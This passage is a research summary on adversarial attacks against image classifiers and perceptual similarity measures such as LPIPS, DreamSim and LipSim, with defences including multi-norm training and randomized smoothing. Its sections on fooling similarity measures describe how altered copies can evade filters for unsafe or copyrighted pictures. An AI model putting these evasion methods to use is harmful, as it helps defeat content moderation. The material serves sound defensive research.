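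One setting of the attack changed pictures by an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.22, or about 56 brightness steps. Against a network with adversarial training, it pushed the correct answer out of the network's top five for 97% of pictures. When shown each altered picture with its original for five seconds and asked which looked unreal, people picked the altered one about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary attack that people spotted about as often was limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 5 steps and succeeded only 37% of the time.

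This is better evidence than the colour experiment because it includes both a robust network and human judges. Ignoring the pixel limit raised the attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points while visibility stayed roughly the same. But people can still notice large changes that look less like noise. In the same study, an attack that altered colours and textures succeeded almost every time, but people picked out its pictures 96% of the time.

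### When the attacker switches to another family

Training against one family of changes often gives little protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and it kept 71% accuracy under attacks within that limit. Under rotations and shifts, its accuracy was about 9%, only 3 points higher than the undefended classifier's. A classifier trained on rotations and shifts had about 83% accuracy under those changes but 0% under ℓ∞ attacks.

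In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks on CIFAR-10, including ReColor, which shifts the colours of a picture. The table shows accuracy for two classifiers, each trained against a single limit.

| Attack | Trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | Trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
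| None | 91% | 86% |
| ℓ2, limit of 0.5 | 70% | 59% |
| ℓ∞, limit of 8/255 | 29% | 51% |
| StAdv (warping) | 1% | 6% |
| Elastic (smoother warping) | 45% | 51% |
| ReColor (colour) | 34% | 56% |
| Simulated snow | 25% | 37% |
| Worst of 12 attacks for each picture | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Some robustness carries over, but how much depends on the details of the attack. StAdv and Elastic both warp the picture, yet the second classifier's accuracy was 6% under one and 51% under the other. The limits on these attacks have no common unit, so a low accuracy may mean that the attack family is harder to resist or only that its limit is looser. The bottom row matters most for security because an attacker can choose the most effective change for each picture. Even the better classifier was right under all 12 attacks for only about one picture in 80.

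Tramèr and Boneh use a mathematical model to explain why robustness to one family of changes can conflict with robustness to another. The correct answer for each input is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong value, which equals the correct answer, for example, 95% of the time, and many weak values, which are mostly noise but slightly correlated with the correct answer. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 with the same sign as the correct answer. Their sum has the correct sign about 98% of the time, so a classifier can do well by using either the strong value or the sum.

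An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak value by 0.04, reversing their average from +0.02 to −0.02, but can hardly change the strong value. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can turn the strong value from +1 into −1, but can change the sum of the weak values, which is about 200, by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong value therefore withstands the ℓ∞ attack, and one that relies on the sum withstands the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however it combines the values, can have an average error across the two attacks below 50%, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer.

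Shifts can create a similar conflict. If the values form a grid, a shift can hide the strong value among the weak ones without changing their sum. The researchers caution that real data are much more complicated than this model, so the proof shows that such conflicts are possible but not how severe they are for photographs.

Raising the training limit can make the conflict worse. Kang and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs in 100 categories, using six attacks that the classifiers had not been trained against: Elastic, an ℓ1 attack, simulated fog and snow, a patterned noise, and changes to compressed JPEG data. For each attack, they added up a classifier's accuracy at six strengths and expressed the sum as a percentage of the total for the best classifiers trained against that attack, so a score of 100 means the classifier matched them. When the ℓ∞ training limit rose from 4 to 32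 steps, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72 to 88, while the average for the six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42 to 32. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 84% to 71%, so part of the decline may reflect a generally worse classifier.

This benchmark covers changes that a defender did not foresee, including many that people would notice, such as fog and snow at high strengths. A later version, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, introduces eighteen new attacks and reports that various defence strategies can improve robustness to unfamiliar ones.

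### Training against several limits together

A defender can respond by including every known family in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this, both of which run one attack from each family on every training picture. The "max" strategy trains on whichever altered picture has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them and averages the losses. If a picture has a loss of 0.2 under noise and 2.0 under rotation, "max" uses 2.0 and "avg" uses 1.1.

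Results also depend on whether researchers average accuracy over attack families or count only the pictures that survive every attack, a measure often called union accuracy. Suppose noise defeats a classifier on pictures 1 to 30 out of 100, and rotation defeats it on pictures 21 to 50. Its average accuracy is 70%, but its union accuracy is 50%, because an attacker who can choose between the two succeeds on 50 pictures. Union accuracy is the relevant measure for an attacker who knows both limits.

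On CIFAR-10, the "max" strategy achieved a union accuracy of 65.7% for ℓ∞ noise and rotations with shifts, compared with 8.7% for the classifier trained on noise alone. If covering two families had caused no loss of accuracy, it could have reached 71%. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, it achieved 61.1% out of a possible 66.2%. Training on several families therefore works fairly well for these pairs, though it lowers accuracy by about 5 points. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of families.

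Training networks to resist changes within ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits together failed on handwritten digits. Only about 50% of images were classified correctly under all three types of attack. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, much like the earlier classifier that rounds pixels to black or white. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels above the threshold, but gradient-based attacks miss these changes because the gradient is zero until the pixels cross it. Networks trained against gradient-based attacks therefore appeared robust until the researchers tried attacks that do not use gradients.

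An attacker who knows the separate limits can also use part of each. If the limits are 30 degrees of rotation and 4 steps of noise, for example, the attacker can rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees and add up to 2 steps of noise. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose the proportions, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A defender who trains against a list of separate changes should therefore also test combinations, especially of noise and movement.

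Training against an additional family of attacks does not necessarily help against families left out of training. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the best score on the six unfamiliar attacks was 50.7 after training with an ℓ2 limit and 50.9 after training with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, which took twice as much computing. Training on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, without adversarial examples, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures. That score was still far below those of networks with adversarial training.

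### Updating a defence when a new attack appears

Dai and colleagues study a defender who has already deployed a classifier, learns of a new attack from a research paper, and wants to respond quickly. The defender first trains against one attack, then continues training briefly whenever another appears. The defender accepts weaker protection during a grace period but wants to strengthen it soon afterwards without losing robustness to older attacks.

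The researchers prove an upper bound on the difference between a classifier's losses under two attacks. The bound depends on how far each attack can move the raw scores that the classifier calculates for the possible answers. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be similar. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (largest distance between the scores for x and the scores for x').

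The program looks for this largest distance within the limit of the attack used in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after an update that used only StAdv.

| Training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 70% | 2% | 28% | 45% | 1% |
| Updated with StAdv | 45% | 55% | 6% | 42% | 6% |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 70% | 48% | 34% | 65% | 31% |
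| Updated with StAdv and penalty | 62% | 62% | 21% | 71% | 21% |

Without the penalty, the update fixed the classifier's weakness to warping but lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 24 points. With the penalty, the first classifier already withstood many warps it had not been trained on, and the update lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by only about 8 points. But the update also lowered its accuracy by 13 points under ℓ∞ attacks, which the defender in this scenario had not yet discovered, so its accuracy under all four attacks fell from 31% to 21%. An attacker who knows which attack prompted the latest update can try older or unrelated attacks first.

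The penalty's advantage mostly disappeared once the defender had trained on all four attacks. The best version with the penalty took 26.9 hours of training in total and withstood all four on 34.9% of pictures. Updating with the "max" strategy and no penalty took 26.8 hours and reached 36.0%, and training from scratch with that strategy took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4%. The penalty is therefore most useful before an update, when the defender does not yet know the next attack.

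Even then, the protection is limited. In the test with 12 attacks, a weaker version of the penalty raised the ℓ2-trained classifier's average accuracy from 44% to 49%, but the share of pictures it classified correctly under every attack rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%. The best variant in that comparison, which penalised changes in the scores under random noise, reached 8.4%. Some defenders train against any change within a limit on a learned measure of visual similarity, such as LPIPS, instead of listing families.

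## Learned measures of visual similarity and attacks on them

An ℓp norm compares two pictures one value at a time and ignores the patterns those values form. Other measures compare small regions of the pictures, or the activations the pictures produce in a neural network. A defender can use one of these measures instead of an ℓp norm to limit an attacker's changes, and websites can use them to recognise copies of banned pictures. In both cases, the attacker can also try to fool the measure, which may be as useful as fooling the classifier.

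### SSIM

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two patches. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual form for patches x and y in one colour channel:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)] × [(2σxy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)].

μx and μy are the average brightness of the patches, σx² and σy² are the variances of their pixel values, and σxy is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable for very dark or flat patches. On a scale from 0 to 255 they are about 6.5 and 58.5. Identical patches score 1, and software usually averages the scores of many small patches.

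If a patch of four pixels has values of 100, 100, 140 and 140, raising each by 10 gives an SSIM of 0.997. Changing the values to 110, 90, 150 and 130 gives 0.90, although the perturbation has the same size in every ℓp norm. People also notice noise sooner than a uniform change in brightness, as Sen and colleagues found with the picture of the macaw.

Hameed and György attacked a handwritten-digit classifier adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Projected gradient descent within that limit fooled the classifier on 7% of the digits. An attack that kept SSIM high and ignored the ℓ∞ limit fooled it on nearly all of them. But SSIM still compares pixels in fixed positions, so it handles small shifts and rotations poorly. It also gave the swapped faces in Sharif and colleagues' test a high similarity score.

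### How LPIPS works

Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and three colleagues introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, in 2018. It relies on a network that has already learned to classify photographs, such as AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. The calculation has five steps:

1. Feed both pictures to the network and record the activations at several layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of activations at every position.
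2. Rescale each list so that its Euclidean length is 1.
3. Subtract the second picture's list from the first picture's list at the same position.
4. Multiply each difference by a weight for that feature, square the results and add them up.
5. Average these sums over all positions in a layer, then add the averages for all layers.

In the notation of Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, this gives

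d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ᵢⱼˡ − ŷᵢⱼˡ)‖².

Here l is the layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of its grid, i and j give the position, x̂ and ŷ are the rescaled lists, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a layer has two features, with activations (3, 4) at some position in the first picture and (4, 3) in the second. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each entry. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the differences become 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.05. If the layer has four positions and the other three match, the layer's average squared difference is 0.0125. If the second picture had produced (6, 8) instead, rescaling would have removed the difference, because only the proportions count.

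The weights come from people's choices in a two-alternative forced-choice test, where they see a reference picture and two distorted versions and say which version is more like the reference. The main collection of these choices, called BAPPS, uses small image patches with noise, blur and other distortions. A small extra network predicts people's choices from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

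On this test, where guessing would score 50%, Kettunen and colleagues report about 69% for LPIPS with VGG and 70% with SqueezeNet, compared with 63% for SSIM and the ℓ2 distance. People averaged only 73.9% because they often disagree with each other, so LPIPS closes more than half the gap between the simple measures and people. Tramèr and colleagues show that a perfectly aligned distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, but LPIPS only has to be better than the ℓp norms to be useful. However, the distortions in this test were not designed to fool LPIPS.

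### Training within an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to limit how much pictures could change in adversarial training. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, searches within an LPIPS distance ε of the original for the altered picture with the highest loss, and trains the classifier on it. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the fitted weights and takes the square root of the total. It can use a separate network, such as AlexNet, or the classifier being trained.

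Projecting a picture back within an LPIPS limit is harder than with an ℓp norm. For an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker only has to clip each value, but no formula gives the nearest picture at an LPIPS distance of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues describe two approximations. One uses Newton's method. It calculates which small pixel changes reduce the LPIPS distance fastest, estimates how large they should be, and repeats this, usually two or three times, until the picture is within the limit.

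The other approximation scales the whole perturbation down. Suppose the altered picture is at a distance of 0.8 and the limit is 0.5. The program tries half the perturbation and finds a distance of 0.35, which is within the limit. It then tries three quarters and finds 0.58, which is too far, so it tries five eighths. Ten such trials determine the right fraction to within about a thousandth. (The paper names Newton's method in its main text but contradicts itself in an appendix about which method it used.)

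Choosing each step is also harder, because the attack must find the step δ that raises the loss most while moving the LPIPS features by no more than η. If J describes how the features respond to each pixel and g is the gradient of the loss, the best step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Suppose that two pixels affect the loss equally, but the features respond to the second pixel only a tenth as strongly. The step then changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first. An attack within an LPIPS limit therefore concentrates on changes that barely affect the LPIPS distance.

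Laidlaw and colleagues call this attack Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent. Their other attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, adds a penalty for exceeding the limit. The penalty's weight starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold whenever a round of the search ends outside the limit. If the final picture still exceeds the limit, a projection brings it back within. For training, they used a faster variant that skips this projection, so some training pictures may exceed the limit.

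They tested the classifiers on attacks not used in this training: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, the StAdv warp, a recolouring attack and, for larger photographs, changes to compressed JPEG data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is for the Lagrangian attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
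| ℓ∞ limit | 87% | 49% | 19% | 5% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| All four attacks, "max" strategy | 84% | 26% | 31% | 40% | 64% | 21% | 1% |
| LPIPS limit, own network | 82% | 30% | 35% | 46% | 71% | 22% | 2% |
| LPIPS limit, AlexNet | 72% | 29% | 33% | 65% | 68% | 28% | 10% |

Perceptual training matched or beat training on all four attacks in a quarter of the time. On photographs in 100 categories, its best version withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained on a single attack. Perceptual training therefore helps a lot when the defender does not know which attack is coming, but a defender who expects only ℓ∞ noise loses about 20 percentage points by choosing it.

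The last column shows that training within the LPIPS limit barely protected the classifiers against an attacker who used the same limit. On the larger photographs, the best accuracy under this attack was 2.4%. These classifiers resist a broader range of familiar attacks than other classifiers do, but they are not robust to every change within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues also asked people online whether pairs of original and altered pictures were the same. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter of a second between them. Participants answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, 9% of pairs from the projected attack at a limit of 0.5, and 27% of pairs from the Lagrangian attack at the same limit. Treated as ordinary yes-or-no answers, these rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for the first attack and 1.1 for the second. Many people could see the second attack,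 although the paper calls it imperceptible. They noticed ℓ∞ noise less often than the second attack at 4 steps (11%) and more often at 8 steps (39%).

Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". This strongly supports using LPIPS to compare attacks, but averages over many pictures are a poor guide to any one picture, and an attacker needs only one on which LPIPS and people disagree.

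### Two ways to fool the measure

Kettunen and colleagues searched for such disagreements in both directions. To make different pictures score as close, they started with a picture a and an unrelated target picture b, and solved

minimise ‖x − b‖², subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε.

The attack makes a picture x as much like b as possible while the measure still rates it within ε of a. The limit ε is the measured distance between a and a slightly noisy copy of a. On average over 30 photographs, the attack moved pictures 16.2 times as far in ℓ2 distance, apparently relative to the noisy copy, under LPIPS with VGG and 15.2 times as far under LPIPS with SqueezeNet. Some results looked very different from a, although LPIPS rated them as no further away than the noisy copy.

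The reverse attack makes similar pictures score as far apart:

maximise d(a, x), subject to ‖a − x‖² ≤ ε.

Changes that were hard to see raised a photograph's LPIPS distance from the original to 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the collection with VGG, and to 1.74 times with SqueezeNet. By this measure, an almost exact copy can be less similar to the original than an unrelated photograph is.

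Both attacks work because LPIPS is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that, for small changes, its greatest sensitivity is about 112 million times its smallest. Because LPIPS grows with the square of a small change, a change in the least sensitive direction could be about 10,000 times larger than one in the most sensitive direction and get the same score.

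These errors hurt different defenders:

| Use of the measure | Harmful error | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting changes too far from a known original, as in a contest | Different pictures score as close | A visible change passes the test |
| Claiming that an attack is unnoticeable | Different pictures score as close | A visible attack gets a low published score |
| Finding copies of copyrighted or unsafe pictures | Similar pictures score as far apart | An altered copy escapes detection |
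| Training a classifier within a limit | Similar pictures score as far apart | An unnoticed change falls outside the training |

Unlike most defenders of classifiers, a defender who searches for copies has a trusted picture to compare with, so attacks on the similarity measure are a practical problem for this defender. An attacker may also make harmless pictures match a banned one, causing the filter to block them.

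### Small changes that reverse a comparison

Distances from different similarity measures have no common scale, so it is hard to tell from them which measure is easier to fool. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, instead counted how often an attack reversed a measure's choice between two images. They used 12,227 examples from the BAPPS dataset, each with a reference image and two distorted versions, where everyone had chosen the same version as more like the reference. They altered that version slightly to make the measure prefer the other one, and checked by eye that the changes were hard to see.

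The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to about 6 steps out of 255; projected gradient descent (PGD), with changes of up to about 4 steps; and an attack that changes a single pixel. The table gives each measure's agreement with people before the attacks, and the share of its correct choices that each attack reversed. DISTS is a learned measure that compares overall features of structure and texture instead of matching every position.

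| Measure | Agreement before attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Before the attacks, LPIPS with AlexNet was 12 points more accurate than the ℓ2 distance. After PGD, LPIPS agreed with people on only about 20% of the sets, while the ℓ2 distance agreed on about 61%. A defender who expects ordinary blur and compression should prefer LPIPS, but one who expects an attacker may do better with the ℓ2 distance. DISTS resisted PGD better than either but was weak against single-pixel changes.

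Attackers can also fool measures they have no access to. Ghildyal and Liu warped pictures to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, kept 2,726 whose changes they judged imperceptible, and tried them on other measures. The warps reversed between 2% and 31% of correct choices, depending on the measure. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised this to between 10% and 43%. Low figures in this test are weak evidence of robustness, because the warps reversed only 3% of correct choices by WaDIQaM-FR, a learned measure, but PGD designed for that measure had reversed essentially all of them.

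### DreamSim

Newer measures use larger networks and compare pictures by content as well as detail. DreamSim, from 2023, joins the features of three networks: CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures alone. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their joined features, so it is 0 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. Its creators tuned DreamSim on NIGHTS, a collection of human judgements of similarity between pictures that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape and number of objects.

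Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, found that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.16% of choices in NIGHTS. When they altered the reference picture within an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.5, agreement fell to 46.27%, slightly worse than guessing. At ε = 2.0, it fell to 0.93%. If the pictures have 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 allows an average change of about a third of a step out of 255, and a limit of 2.0 allows about 1.3 steps.

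DreamSim's score of 0.93% is far below chance, so the attacker effectively controls which picture it selects. Closer agreement with people on ordinary pictures did not make DreamSim harder to fool. CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO each scored above 93% before the attack and below 20% under attack at ε = 2.0.

### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the two pictures being compared. A change that barely affects the LPIPS score under one transformation may affect it more under another. Each time, both pictures undergo the same transformation, which can be a shift of up to 7 pixels, a mirror flip, a swap of colour channels, a change in brightness, a reduction in size, or a combination of these. E-LPIPS also compares more layers than LPIPS does, including the raw pixels, and randomly switches off about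 1% of the network's activations.

When attackers knew the whole method and optimised over its random choices, they moved pictures 3.0 times ε, compared with 16.2 times for LPIPS with VGG. The reverse attack raised the distance to 0.63 times that between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times for LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues added the parts of the design one after another. The movement in the first attack fell from 16.3 times ε to 14.5 with more layers and a different way of pooling activations, to 10.8 with shifts and mirror images, to 6.3 with colour changes, to 4.6 with several image sizes, and to 3.0 with dropout. Agreement with people stayed at 69%.

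Random transformations had already failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues attribute their better results with E-LPIPS to how much of the network an attacker has to control. Fooling a classifier only requires changing its final output, whereas a measure such as LPIPS compares activations throughout the network. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that E-LPIPS is safe from better attacks.

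Ghildyal and Liu's results give a reason for caution about E-LPIPS. Their warped pictures, designed for LPIPS with AlexNet, reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct choices but only 6% of those of LPIPS with VGG. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised these figures to 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. E-LPIPS transforms both pictures in the same way, so a warp of one relative to the other remains. Kettunen and colleagues also recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance, which takes about 330 times as much computation as a single LPIPS score.

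### Adversarial training of the measure

Adversarial training, which is used to protect classifiers, can also protect a similarity measure. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) altered one of the two distorted pictures during training and fitted the LPIPS weights so that the prediction still matched people's choices. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS, agreement with people without an attack was 69.8% for LPIPS and 69.2% for R-LPIPS. When an attack altered one picture within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, agreement fell to 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS.

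The gain is only 2.5 points, and the attack was probably too weak to show how either measure would perform against a strong one. Ghildyal and Liu used changes of at most 4 steps to reverse 78% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with AlexNet, and they worked only with pictures on which people were unanimous.

The R-LPIPS paper also describes noise with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or nearly 13 steps, that gave most pictures an LPIPS distance above 0.5. The same pictures had very small R-LPIPS distances. Ghazanfari and colleagues count this as a success because they consider the noise nearly imperceptible. But in Redgrave and Czajka's study, people detected more than 80% of altered pictures at 8 steps. If people can see this noise too, training has made R-LPIPS insensitive to a visible change, much as training with too large a limit makes a classifier insensitive to the strokes that turn a 3 into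 an 8.

Laidlaw and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier from perceptual adversarial training had 9.8% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues cut this to 0.2% by using an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5 instead, and conclude that an attacker with a better measure can break the defence. However, R-LPIPS tends to give smaller values than LPIPS, so the same limit may simply permit larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues judged the changes invisible from examples, without testing this on people.

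In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) got better results by training the whole network instead of the weights alone. One of their methods, called FARE, needs no human judgements. It alters each training picture, within an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, to change its features as much as possible. It then trains the network to keep the altered picture's features close to those the original network gives the unaltered picture. The table shows agreement with human judgements before and after an attack on the reference picture with the same limit.

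| Network | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

Here robust training raised agreement with people, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. It also helped when Croce and colleagues used CLIP to detect unsafe pictures by comparing them with known examples. Without an attack, the robust version and its competitors all scored around 90% or more. Under attacks within 8/255 designed to get unsafe pictures classified as safe, the robust version was still 75% accurate, while its competitors fell below 40%.

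This defence looks very different on the two collections of human choices. NIGHTS covers content, such as whether two pictures show the same pose, and suits a defender who searches for copies or unsafe material. BAPPS covers noise, blur and other visible distortions, so it is closer to what a limit on noticeable change has to measure. On BAPPS, the attacker still made the robust versions wrong on more than three quarters of choices.

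### Provable bounds

LipSim has a proof of robustness as well as test results. Its network is designed to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that changing a picture moves its features by no more than the ℓ2 size of the change, and the features have length 1. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, altering one picture by δ changes its LipSim distance from any other picture by at most ‖δ‖₂.

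The proof also gives a certified radius for each comparison. Suppose the reference is at a distance of 0.22 from one picture and 0.30 from another, so the first is closer by 0.08. If the features of the two pictures are 0.4 apart, the radius is 0.08 / 0.4, or 0.2. No perturbation of the reference with an ℓ2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the comparison.

To build LipSim, the researchers trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim's features and then tuned it on NIGHTS. Under real attacks, LipSim's agreement with people fell from 85.58% to 82.89% at ε = 0.5 and to 72.20% at ε = 2.0, where DreamSim's agreement was near zero. The agreement that LipSim can guarantee is much lower than these measured figures. The table shows two versions of LipSim, trained to prefer the right picture by different margins.

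| Training margin | Before attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.58% | 62.88% | 35.36% | 11.18% |
| 0.5 | 82.89% | 66.39% | 44.90% | 23.46% |

These radii resemble the usual ℓ∞ limits, but they are ℓ2 norms. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a norm of 108/255, or about 0.42, means an average change of less than a third of a brightness step. The true robustness at that distance lies between the certified share and the share that survived the attacks, because the attacks may miss changes that would succeed and the proof may underestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues doubt that the measure is practical because it loses so much agreement with people's judgments even without an attack.

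The guarantee also uses the ℓ2 norm, which a perceptual measure was supposed to replace. A one-pixel shift that people barely notice can have an ℓ2 norm of 26, far outside any certified radius. Classifiers built on the same principle have the same limitation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, interprets their certificates as lower bounds on the Euclidean distance to the boundary between classes.

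The bound on LipSim's distance prevents tiny changes from producing large distances, which helps a defender who searches for copies, but it doesn't prevent very different pictures from having a small distance. A measure that gave every pair of pictures a distance of 0 would satisfy the bound, so a defender who wants to reject visible changes needs other evidence that LipSim responds to them.

### Different measures, different blind spots

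One learned measure may be a poor guide to another. *JLD* (2026) describes a measure that counts only the changes in a network's features that affect the network's output. It compared random noise with two kinds of designed perturbation on eight reference pictures, all at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels, or an average change of about 2.5 steps. Perturbations designed to have little effect on the new measure produced 1.23 times the distance of random noise on that measure, but 14.5 times on LPIPS with VGG. Perturbations designed to maximise the new measure produced 134 times the distance of random noise on it, but only 1.23 times on LPIPS with VGG.

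An attacker who knows which measure the defender uses can therefore choose a perturbation that scores low on it, even if another measure would flag the change. In this experiment, using both measures would have exposed both kinds of perturbation. The results only compare the measures with each other, so they don't show which is closer to what people see.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality scores for its attacks, including LPIPS and a version of SSIM, on the grounds that individual scores disagree about adversarial pictures and attackers can optimise against them. Several scores describe an attack more fully than one does, provided the attack was not designed to satisfy them. They are weaker as a defence, because an attacker who knows which scores are used can add a penalty for each and search for a picture that satisfies them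 all, as with several ℓp limits.

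## Certificates of robustness with a fixed radius

Several defences described so far looked robust until someone tried a better attack. A certificate proves that no change within a stated radius alters the classifier's answer, so it holds regardless of which attacks researchers have tried. Knowing the radius, the classifier and the proof doesn't help an attacker who stays within that radius. But the proof doesn't cover larger changes, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

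### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier, and build a "smoothed" classifier around it. The smoothed classifier handles a picture x in three steps:

1. Make many copies of x and add fresh random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ.
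2. Let the base classifier label every noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture x + δ whose perturbation has an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, as z does in the formula for d′. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

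The proof works because the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ are nearly the same collection of pictures when δ is small. Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender, given that it labels 90% of the copies of x "cat". It turns out to be one that separates cats from dogs with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With only two labels, this classifier's share of "cat" answers falls from pA to

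Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For a perturbation with a norm of 0.3, the share falls from 90% to about 75%. It reaches 50% at a norm of 0.64, where "dog" can take over. Any other base classifier with the same 90% share at x keeps its majority at least that long.

Cohen and colleagues also show that pA, pB and σ alone cannot certify a larger radius. For every longer perturbation, some base classifier has the same shares at x but gives a different answer at x + δ. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier. This proof does not use any, so it works for networks of any size or design.

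The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 brightness steps. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the radius in the example is 0.64. Defenders train the base classifier on noisy pictures, but it still makes more mistakes as σ rises. The table shows results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the best noise level for each radius.

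| ℓ2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

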